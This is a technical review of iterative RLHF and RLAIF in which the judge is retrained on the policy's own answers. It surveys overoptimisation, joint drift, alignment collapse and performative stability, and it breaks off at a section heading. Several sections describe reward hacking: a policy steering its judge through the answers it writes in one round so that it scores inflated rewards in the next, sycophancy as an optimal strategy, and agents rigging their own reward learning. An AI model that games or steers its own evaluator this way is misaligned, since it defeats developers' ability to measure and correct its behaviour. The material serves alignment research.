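# Retraining the Judge on the Policy's Own Outputs: Correction and Joint Drift in Iterative RLHF and RLAIF

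## How a judge is retrained on the policy's answers, and what could go right or wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to those comparisons, then use its scores to train the language model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI system makes the comparisons. The language model being trained is called the *policy*. The *judge* scores the policy's answers during training. It is either a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons to output a single number, or a language model instructed to grade answers.

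A policy trained against one judge for long enough tends to produce answers that the judge misjudges. Developers usually respond by sampling answers from the improved policy, getting new labels for them, retraining the judge, and training the policy against the new judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, asked whether this solves the problem, postpones it, or brings it back in different forms. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, raise the possibility that the policy and the judge adapt to each other and often converge on shared blind spots.

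Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the method's core statistical model, a model of paired comparisons, in 1952. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, trace the method's modern popularity to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players without access to a reward function. Researchers then applied the method to text, first to summaries and then to general assistants. Anthropic and Meta later trained their assistants in repeated rounds.

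### From comparisons to a score

Why comparisons, and not marks out of ten? People struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two answers, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*. The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to scores. If the judge gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is

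P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. Answer A explains that the combination can be risky and tells the user what to check with a pharmacist. Answer B says there is no problem. The judge gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. From the gap of 1.5, the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. If the labeller picks A, the judge's loss is −ln(0.82) ≈ 0.20. If the labeller picks B, the loss is −ln(0.18) ≈ 1.70. Fitting adjusts the judge's parameters to minimise the total loss over all the labelled pairs. Each pair's influence on the adjustment is proportional to the error in the predicted probability, so a pair that the judge already predicts well hardly changes it.

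The judge's predictions depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both would not change them. A judge's scores therefore have no natural zero, and a 3 from this month's judge need not mean the same as a 3 from last month's.

Even a large set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write, and the judge has to generalise to the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that sparse feedback and function approximation together produce inaccurate scores for answers outside the training data. A *blind spot* is a kind of answer that the judge scores wrongly, either because its training labels didn't cover the relevant difference between answers or because it cannot represent that difference. New labels can fix the first problem, but they help much less when the judge is too small to use them.

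### Training against the score

With the judge in hand, developers train the policy to raise

average score − β × (KL distance from the starting model)

The *KL distance* measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's answer distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this distance is penalised. A policy that solved this problem perfectly would multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to give either of the two ibuprofen answers, the new policy's odds of giving A rather than the other answer are 4.5 to 1 at β = 1, 20 to 1 at β = 0.5, and over three million to 1 at β = 0.1.

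Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give a simple reason for penalising the policy as it moves away from its starting point. A policy that only maximised a safety score would tend to decline every question. But the penalty does not correct the judge's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the penalty's strength and found that it worked much like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but its answers were no better than those of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

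Gao and colleagues are better known for measuring what happens when training does not stop. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the people. Its score is the *gold reward*, a stand-in for true human preference that experimenters can query but that the policy never trains on. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and judges of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The experimenters then either trained the policy against a judge or used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, they found that under best-of-n sampling

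gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the judge. This curve climbs, peaks at d = a/2b, and then falls. The judge's own score goes on climbing. Training past the peak is *overoptimisation*: a higher judge score no longer means a better answer. The formula is more than a curve drawn through old points, since the team settled on it with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with d × (a − b × ln d) in place of the first expression.

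Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. If the longer answer was better in every pair the judge was trained on, it could not have learned at what length answers stop getting better. Policies also move far from the starting model during training. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion.

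Developers could collect more comparisons at the start instead, but this helps only up to a point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold range over which the square root of the logarithm rises by about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the data for the smallest judge almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. However, their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs doesn't yet know anything about which answers are good, and in their experiments all the answers came from the unimproved policy. Retraining the judge breaks both conditions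 because the second batch of answers comes from a policy that the first batch of labels has already shaped, so a second round might achieve what a larger first round could not.

### One round, and then another

The simulation by Wolf and colleagues is a convenient example, because they spell out every step. A *round* has four:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
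2. **Label.** A labeller marks the better answer in each pair. In the simulation, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for people.
3. **Fit the judge.** A much smaller model, with 70 million parameters in the basic version, learns from the labelled pairs by the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. **Train the policy.** The policy, with 410 million parameters, trains against that judge for 6,000 steps under a KL penalty.

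In round two, the policy from round one writes new pairs of answers. These are *on-policy data*, meaning answers from the current policy rather than an older or different model. Suppose round one made the policy brisk and reassuring about medicines. Answers that are brisk, reassuring and wrong were rare in the first batch but are common in the second, so the labeller sees many of them and the new judge can learn that they are bad.

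Developers can then train the new judge on the new pairs alone, on all pairs so far, or on a sample of fixed size. They can use the newest judge by itself or combine it with earlier judges. They can continue training the policy from where it stopped, restart from the original model, or start somewhere in between. In this simulation, each new judge starts from the same base model, so when developers use only the newest judge, an old error can return only through the pairs or through the policy that wrote them. The labeller stays the same throughout and is therefore an *anchor*, a source of correction that neither the policy nor the judge can change.

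Some methods called iterative RLHF do not retrain the judge. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labellers, so they trained one reward model on public preference data and used it to label a fresh batch of the policy's answers in every iteration. The policy learned directly from those labels. Because the reward model was never retrained, any errors it had at the start remained at the end.

### Where the labels come from

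A judge can only learn from retraining what the labels contain, so it matters who or what supplies them. Labels come from four main sources.

**Fresh human labels** are the obvious anchor for the judge. People compare the policy's current answers and say which they prefer, but these preferences don't fully capture what developers want. Gao and colleagues identify the gap between labels and actual human intent as a separate source of overoptimisation, which their experiments deliberately exclude by defining the gold reward as correct. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) shows this gap in practice. It found that human annotators prefer more assertive answers, that assertiveness distorts their marking of errors, and that overall preference scores underweight factual accuracy.

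**A fixed AI labeller** compares answers against written *principles*, such as a constitution or a rubric. It costs little, and training does not alter it, so it too counts as an anchor, but an anchor can hold training to a bad standard. Wang and colleagues describe the target of RLAIF as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. Those blind spots may differ from human ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of answers about images with ratings from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. This AI labeller leaned towards cautious answers, unlike human annotators, who leaned towards assertive ones.

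**Signals from the policy itself** can update the judge without any new verdicts on the answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that takes in the policy's hidden states, the internal activations behind its text. A small added component learns to use them in every round, while most of the reward model stays unchanged. This lets the judge track changes in the policy, which should help with unfamiliar answers. But the judge can still disagree with people, because hidden states carry no information about whether people wanted those changes.

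**A policy that grades itself** has no separate labeller. Xiong and colleagues contrast this "self-rewarding" design with their own, which takes its signal from a person or an external model. In the self-rewarding design, every update to the policy also changes the grader, so the grades have no fixed reference unless something else provides one.

### Four outcomes

To tell the possible outcomes apart, we need a measurement from outside the loop. After each round, we pair fresh answers from the current policy with alternatives, some from the same policy and some from the starting model. We then ask people who have the time and means to check the answers which one in each pair they endorse. The *disagreement* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks differently from them. It will never reach zero, because people also differ among themselves.

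- **Correction:** disagreement falls over the rounds towards the floor, and the answers improve by the standard of the people checking.
- **Cycling between errors:** each round removes one error and lets in another. The kind of mistake changes, old mistakes may return, and disagreement shows no lasting decline.
- **A stable shared error:** the policy and the judge stop changing while disagreement is still above the floor. More rounds with the same source of labels leave it there.
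- **Runaway:** disagreement grows with each round and the answers get worse by the standard of the people checking.

*Joint drift* means that the policy and the judge agree more with each other while agreeing less with what people would endorse. Runaway is joint drift that does not stop. A stable shared error may result from joint drift that has stopped, or it may have been in the labels from the start.

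| Outcome | Judge's score during policy training | Disagreement with people | Quality by people's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Rises | Falls towards the floor | Improves |
| Cycling | Rises | Goes up and down | No lasting gain |
| Stable shared error | Rises, then levels off | Settles above the floor | Levels off too low |
| Runaway | Rises | Grows | Falls |

The first column of results barely helps to tell the rows apart. Policy training is meant to raise the judge's score, so a rise shows only that the optimiser works. Comparing scores across rounds doesn't help either, because each new judge's scale has its own zero point. The same problem occurs with other kinds of reward. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of self-improving code agents in which reward rose without a matching gain on held-out tests in 73.8% of attempts to optimise code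 for graphics processors.

Testing a judge on a held-out set of labelled pairs may not show whether a repair has worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a common kind of repair, in which a developer removes a single bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and then checks the result on a fixed audit set. Successful removal, a shift to another bias, and an overcorrection that makes the answers worse can all produce identical results on that set, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in it. This happens because the answers in the audit set are not the ones the newly optimised policy writes. Testing on the new policy's own answers while tracking several possible biases at once does distinguish the three cases, but none of the 30 published repair methods surveyed in the paper reports the evidence needed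 to do so.

The theorem is about editing a reward model, not retraining one on new labels. But a retrained judge has a similar problem, because its newest test pairs always come from the policy as it was before the latest round of training.

### When "be helpful" comes to mean "sound confident"

Suppose the principle is "be helpful". This could mean that an answer should leave the user better informed, or that it should sound confident. In the first batch of answers, the two readings mostly pick the same winner, because the starting model tends to sound confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. The judge can therefore fit the labels well on either reading. If it learns the second, training makes the policy sound confident about everything, including when it is wrong, and the two readings start to pick different winners. The effect of retraining the judge then depends on the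 labels and on what the judge can learn from them.

If the labellers check the facts, they mark down the confident falsehoods, and the retrained judge learns to give no reward for a confident tone without accuracy. With this kind of correction, an outside check would find fewer confident mistakes in each round, while correct answers could stay as confident as before.

Suppose the labellers or developers react to the tone itself and penalise confidence. The policy starts to hedge, even about the boiling point of water. In the next round, labellers tire of the hedging and favour firm answers again, so the errors cycle. Lamparth and colleagues observed one error replacing another in a real training run. They penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a fixed reward model. The answers became shorter but more confident, and accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions,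 although scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was the cause. Because the judge was never retrained, this is evidence that one error can replace another, but not yet that errors cycle.

For a shared error to be stable, the labellers only need to make the same mistake as the judge. If they are in a hurry and reward assurance, as the annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tended to, each new batch of labels reinforces the judge's error. The judge then predicts held-out labels very well and the policy stops changing, so training looks finished. Only someone who looked up the drug interactions would notice the problem. Comparing the policy's answers with one another would reveal little, because by now they all sound equally sure, so the outside check needs some answers from the starting model.

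Runaway is easiest to picture when the policy grades itself. A round of training that makes its answers more confident may also make its grading more favourable to confidence, so the next round pushes further in the same direction. Its grades would improve while an outside check found a growing number of confident mistakes. But runaway may not require self-grading. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that the loop can reinforce itself even when the labels come from an outside source that never changes. The policy moves into the judge's blind spots, its answers become the judge's next training set, and retraining on them reinforces the errors. In the paper's small neural-network experiments, this was particularly likely when the judge lacked the capacity to represent the true standard. A judge that can register tone but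 not truth lacks that capacity, and correct labels on every pair would not by themselves fix the problem.

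## What mathematical models of the retraining loop predict

A toy model with one number in it is enough to produce correction, cycling, a stable shared error and runaway. Suppose that answers differ in a single trait, a, such as the firmness of their wording. Some firmness helps the reader and too much misleads, so let the true value of an answer be

U(a) = a − a²/4

This is 0 at a = 0, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is back at 0 by a = 4. In each round the policy writes answers spread evenly around its current a, a labeller gives every answer its value, and the judge fits a straight line to those values. A line can't follow the curve, but its slope, 1 − a/2, equals the curve's slope at the policy's current position. The policy then shifts a in the direction in which the line rises. (Real labellers compare answers instead of valuing them, which the toy model ignores.)

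| Set-up | a in successive rounds | True value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy moves by the slope | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … towards 2 | 0, 0.75, 0.94, 0.98, … towards 1 | Correction |
| Policy always moves by 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 3, 1.5, 3, … | 0, 0.94, 0.75, 0.94, 0.75, … | Cycling |
| Labels are too high by 0.5a | 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.63, … towards 3 | 0, 0.94, 0.98, 0.90, … towards 0.75 | Stable shared error |
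| The first judge stays in place | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0, … | Runaway |

A policy that moves by the slope of the refitted line halves its distance from the best answer every round, because the line flattens as the policy nears the top of the curve. A policy that always moves by 1.5 has equally good information about direction, but it overshoots the top, then moves back when the refitted line slopes the other way.

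With biased labels, the line's slope is 1.5 − a/2, which reaches zero at a = 3. There the judge, the labeller and the policy all agree, and the answers are worth 0.75. After two rounds, the policy is at 2.25 and its answers are worth 0.98, so an outside check would show that they are nearly perfect and better than in the round before. Their value falls toward 0.75 only in later rounds.

In this example, runaway is overoptimisation against a judge that nobody corrects. Refitting the judge doesn't help if the old judge supplies the labels, because fitting a line to the old line's scores just reproduces the old line.

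### Collapse with correct labels

If the judge has no constant term, its line has to pass through zero. When the policy's answers all lie close to a, the best such line has slope U(a)/a = 1 − a/4, which stays positive until a = 4. A policy that moves by the slope goes from 0 to 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and so on towards 4, where its answers have zero value. Yet the labels are correct throughout, and each refitted judge gives the policy's current answers the correct score. The error is in the slope, which the judge uses to predict the value of answers the policy has not written yet.

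Gauthier and colleagues built a general theory of this kind of failure. They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the judge is the follower, which responds with the best fit to the data the policy produces. The leader's objective is a high score from the judge after that fit.

The toy example shows what this changes. If a rises slightly and the judge stays fixed, the policy's score rises at the rate 1 − a/4. But the next judge will have a flatter line. Its slope falls by 1/4 for each unit of a, which costs an answer at position a a further a/4. Adding the two effects gives 1 − a/2, the slope of the true value. In general,

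total gradient = ordinary policy gradient + (effect of the judge's parameters on the average score) × (effect of the policy on the judge's parameters)

The product at the end is the *parameter-steering term*. Standard iterative RLHF omits it because the training algorithm treats the current judge as fixed. In the toy example, the best point is a = 2, where the ordinary gradient is +0.5 and the steering term is −0.5, so the two cancel. A policy that follows only the ordinary gradient moves past this point.

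Gauthier and colleagues then rewrite the total gradient as the gradient of ordinary training against a different reward. They use influence functions, a statistical tool that measures how much a fitted model's parameters shift when one training example gets slightly more weight. The *effective reward* of an answer is the judge's score plus the rate at which the judge's average score for the policy's answers would rise if that answer got more weight in the judge's training data. If the extra weight would lower that average, the answer's effective reward is lower than its current score.

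If the judge is linear in some set of features, has a constant term and learns by unpenalised least squares, the second part equals the label minus the score, so the effective reward is the label itself. This supports the claim that a policy with foresight corrects for the judge's errors, but it also makes the claim less surprising, because the full correction amounts to rewarding the policy with the labels directly. A developer who could label every candidate answer would not need a judge.

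Gauthier and colleagues call the self-reinforcing loop that arises without the steering term *alignment collapse*. In an informal account in their appendix, the judge corrects an overrated region only after the policy has moved to another one, which resembles cycling between errors. However, the one equilibrium they characterise exactly is a stable error. They assume a linear judge without a constant term, labels that are always correct, and a policy that gives its best response in every round. Under these assumptions, they prove that the policy stays in the direction in which the first judge happened to point and settles beyond the best point in that direction.

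If the first judge already points straight at the target, solving the equation for the resting point with the constants from the paper's linear simulation puts the policy 44% past the target, with about half the achievable utility. The judge's score for the policy's answer at that point equals the answer's true utility, apart from a tiny effect of weight decay, which shrinks the judge's parameters slightly at each step. A developer who tested this judge on fresh answers from the policy would therefore find almost no error.

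### The proposed correction and its tests

Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds the missing term to the score during policy training. Computing the exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the judge, which is infeasible for large models, so they offer two substitutes. The relaxed version, which requires the true utility, subtracts the amount by which the judge overrates an answer, multiplied by how sensitive that answer's score is to the judge's parameters. The lookahead version uses only the last two judges and, in its simplest form, adds the change in an answer's score from the old judge to the new one. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the judge probably still overrates the answer, and the correction lowers the score further.

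A simulation tested the relaxed version in a setting where an answer is a point in ten-dimensional space and its true utility is a narrow peak of height 10. The judge was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, it received five correctly labelled answers per round and trained on the latest 50. Standard training first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. FPO ended close to the peak, and the result held over five random seeds.

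Two further experiments used standard training without FPO. Widening the judge's layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Letting the small judge keep training on every answer it had received also brought the policy near the peak, whereas enlarging its memory from 1 answer to 500 gave no consistent improvement. The paper bases its conclusion about weak judges on the first result, but the full-history experiment complicates that conclusion because the same small judge did well enough there. Part of the small judge's problem must have been that it lost what it had learned about regions the policy had left. Neither remedy involves foresight, and a developer can buy both a bigger judge and a complete archive of labels.

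The theory also assumes *strong convexity*, meaning that the judge's training loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The judge then has one best response, which shifts smoothly as the data change. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points along a training run of their own simulation, and it failed at every one. They also found that the relaxed correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that uses the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But both formulas come from the same convex theory, so their agreement doesn't establish that either one predicts how a real network changes when developers retrain it.

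The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. In each round, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens and was trained to imitate one of them. Standard training chose the candidate that the judge scored highest, while FPO added its correction before choosing. The judge was a small pretrained reward model in which only the final layer was trained further. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B stood in for the human and rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba, then compared the answers that the trained policies gave to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

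| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The large margin for relaxed FPO is hard to interpret. Relaxed FPO used the frozen model to label all eight candidates before picking one, while standard training used it to label only the candidate already picked, so some of the advantage must come from having more labels. Some may also come from caution. In the paper's own sample of answers, the relaxed version often declines to answer, even on easy questions such as which Gulf state's name begins with "United". The grader had instructions to penalize confident falsehoods, which favors a policy that declines difficult questions.

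Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because it picks candidates without extra labels. Its estimate of whether the judge was overrating a candidate had the right sign about 93% of the time, and the estimate changed the choice in 224 of 500 rounds. The gain was small. Gauthier and colleagues report p = 0.029 from a one-sided test, which would be about 0.057 two-sided, and they trained with a single random seed.

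A more basic problem is that the frozen "human" is the model the policy started from. Its ratings favour answers that model would have found likely, so they pull the policy back towards it. A method that follows those ratings more closely may do better on TruthfulQA only because it changes the policy less. Comparing the trained policies with the untrained model would have helped settle this and indicated whether standard training made the answers worse at all, but the three published comparisons are only between trained policies.

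The labels in all these experiments are correct by definition, so the results are evidence that a weak or forgetful judge can mislead a policy even when the labeller is perfect. They have no bearing on cases where the labeller is wrong. Foresight wouldn't help in those cases, because in the toy example with biased labels, a policy that fully anticipated the judge's retraining would go directly to a = 3.

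### When foresight corrects the judge and when it steers it

Gauthier and colleagues give developers reasons both to want and to avoid a policy that takes the judge's retraining into account. They describe such a policy as naturally self-correcting, but elsewhere in the paper they describe sycophancy, or telling people what they like to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the judge into overrating its answers. Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the judge later scores the same answers it was retrained on.

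In the Stackelberg game, the judge is trained on the same answers it scores. Any answer that the judge overrates enters its training data with a correct label, so the excess score disappears before the policy can benefit from it. In actual training, the rounds happen one after another. The answers from round one train a judge that then scores different answers in round two, so a policy could produce one kind of answer to shape the judge and another kind to get high scores from it.

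In the toy example, suppose that the judge has its constant term again, the labels are correct, and a is restricted to the range from 0 to 4. Training maximises the sum of the scores that a judge fitted to the round-one answers gives to the answers from both rounds. A policy that writes the best answers, at a = 2, scores 1 in each round, for a total of 2. A policy that starts at a = 0 scores 0 in round one, but the judge fitted there has a slope of 1, so the policy can move to a = 4 in round two and score 4. This is the highest possible total, even though the answers are worthless in both rounds and the labeller has made no mistake.

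Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking is worth 10 under the banker reward, and medicine is worth 1 under the doctor reward. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own reward by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the reward it expects to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not alter.

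Riggable learning leads to strange behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point under either reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better under either reward. Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid world. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid asking and went straight for the money. Because it had not learned which reward was correct, it credited itself with 4.9 points, although it had earned −0.1 under the doctor reward.

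They add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and iterative RLHF is such a process. Correct labels aren't enough to make the judge uninfluenceable, even though they report facts that the policy can't change. As the two-round plan shows, a judge with limited capacity learns different things from different samples of correctly labelled answers, and the policy supplies the sample.

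Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the agent a counterfactual reward, the one people *would have* specified if nobody had switched the agent on. The closest equivalent for a judge would be to train it only on answers from a fixed model, which the current policy cannot affect. But the judge would then lose the on-policy data that lets retraining correct the policy's new errors.

This matters only if training rewards long-term planning, and ordinary policy training doesn't. It raises the current judge's score without accounting for the next judge. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners trained this way are reliably short-sighted. They call an incentive *hidden* when acting on it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it weren't there. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against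 its own past self. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next turn. A learner trained only on the present turn should always defect.

Simple learners trained only on the present turn did not cooperate with their future selves. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each was still trained only on the present turn. Q-learning, a basic method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without population-based training. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate and also changed the simulated users faster.

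Language-model developers may unintentionally run an outer loop of this kind. If they take several policies through multiple rounds and keep the one with the highest final score, they select for whatever raised that score, including earlier answers that made the judge easier to exploit. It is unclear whether selecting among a handful of runs is strong enough to matter, because the experiments used tiny learners and worked best with much larger populations.

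As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tested rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner doesn't get the later benefit of its own actions. For judges, this would mean scoring each policy with a judge retrained on another policy's answers. Rotation removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

### A judge can be right about the data it causes

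A loop may also settle without any foresight. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began research on performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it will later learn from. For example, a traffic forecast can change traffic by sending drivers onto an empty road. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. To test whether a judge is stable, developers would train a policy against it, label the policy's answers and refit the judge on those labels. The judge is stable if refitting leaves it unchanged.

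Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on how strongly the policy is penalized for distance. Suppose that in the toy example, with a constant term and correct labels, the policy now restarts from a = 0 in every round. If the judge has slope m, the penalty stops the policy at a = km, where a weaker penalty means a larger k. The next judge then has slope 1 − km/2. At k = 1, the slopes are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching two-thirds. At k = 2, the policy alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely. At k = 3, it moves to 3, then −1.5, then 5.25, and the swings keep growing. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by k/2, so retraining converges only when k is below 2.

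The general theorem has the same form. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates it in terms of how far the data move when the model changes, how strongly the data affect the gradient of the loss, and how sharply the loss curves. If the product of the first two quantities, divided by the third, is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. The theorem requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and data that respond smoothly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining can diverge.

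At least two of these assumptions, strong convexity and smooth response, look doubtful for language models. Strong convexity failed even in the small simulation by Gauthier and colleagues. Smooth response fails wherever a small change in scores can flip a decision. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a slightly different judge may rank a different answer first. Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable model may not exist when the data respond to the model in jumps.

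They also prove that if the loss is convex, a stable *mixture* of models always exists, even if the data change abruptly in response to the deployed model. The developer draws a model at random from the mixture each time, and no single model would do better than the mixture on the resulting data. This lends some support to keeping earlier judges in use alongside the newest one. The guarantee has little practical use, because the number of models developers must deploy grows with the number of parameters, and a judge with 70 million parameters would need far more rounds than anyone runs.

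*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to a system that routes prompts between language models and learns from the responses its routing produces. When samples are finite, sampling errors from one round carry over into the next round's data. Confidence intervals that account only for the current round's error can therefore miss the stable point much more often than their stated confidence level implies.

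Some loops cycle because people's preferences are circular. Suppose people prefer brief answers to thorough ones, thorough answers to friendly ones, and friendly answers to brief ones. No single score can represent this, so a Bradley-Terry judge cannot learn it from any number of labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that learns directly from comparisons of its own samples, without a separate judge. It proves that under circular preferences the policy can oscillate indefinitely if its updates are aggressive and most of the samples are its own. If the preferences are consistently ordered, the same settings can make the policy give nearly the same answer every time. Weaker updates and more samples from other sources make the process settle. People's preferences never change in this model, so a policy that keeps changing does not prove that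 the labels are drifting.

Even if the loop settles, the stable point may be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that it is close to the best achievable when the model has only a weak effect on the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a simple case in which the only stable point is the worst possible point. With illustrative numbers, a model with parameter t causes data at 0.75t, and its loss on that data is −0.25t². The best-fitting parameter for data at z is z, so each retraining multiplies t by 0.75. Starting from t = 4, the parameter falls to 3, then 2.25, and continues towards 0. Although each retraining finds the best model for the latest data, the loss rises from −4 to −2.25 to −1.27 and approaches its maximum of 0.

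This constructed case doesn't show how often real loops behave so badly, but it does show that a judge that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data available there never count against the model. The same caution applies to convergence proofs for other versions of the loop, including the bound in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which settles at a fixed point for policies that grade themselves.

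In this literature, the best model is the one with the lowest prediction error on the data that its own use produces. A judge could achieve that by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to tell apart, whether or not people would endorse them.

What would pull a loop towards the right answer is some part of the labels that the model cannot affect. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how little of this may be enough. Suppose that an answer's average label is s plus e times the current judge's score, where s is the answer's quality and e measures how strongly labels echo the judge, perhaps because people have grown used to what the model writes. Developers refit the judge by least squares with a penalty p on large scores. Then

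new score = (s + e × old score) / (1 + p)

With e = 2 and no penalty, the echo doubles every round and overwhelms the quality signal. With p = 4, the scores settle at s/3 regardless of the first judge. These scores rank the answers correctly but are too small, which a developer can offset by weakening the KL penalty. This is the best formal argument for an anchor, because retraining can recover the right ranking even when the echo is many times stronger than the quality signal.

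The argument depends on some generous assumptions. Hardt's judge can represent any function, so the result doesn't cover judges that can't. The correct ranking also requires the echo to be equally strong for all answers. Suppose a hedged answer has quality 0.5 and no echo, while a confident answer has quality 0.4 and an echo of 1. With p = 1, the scores settle at 0.25 and 0.4, and the worse answer wins. Finally, s includes everything in the labels that the judge does not influence. That includes a labeller's fixed liking for confident answers as well as the quality of those answers, and retraining converges to the sum of the two.

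## Experiments in which the true preference is known

Video games keep score, so researchers can train an agent from comparisons alone and then check how well it plays. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used simulated labels based on the score to test whether a judge needs new comparisons while the policy is learning. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the judge captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to odd behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally could go on forever. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, instead took the judge from the end of their most successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch.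 This did not work significantly better than updating the judge during training in any of the games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it worked much worse, because the agent found loopholes that raised the judge's score while the game score collapsed. Probably the comparisons from the original run covered the first agent's mistakes, and the second agent made different ones. A shortage of labels can't explain the result, since the frozen judge had learned from all 6,800 comparisons in that run.

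For language models, there is no true preference score to look up, so experimenters use a gold reward model instead. Gauthier and colleagues did this in their Llama-3.2-1B test, but every policy trained against a judge that was still learning. Without a fixed judge for comparison, the test can't show whether retraining helps.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

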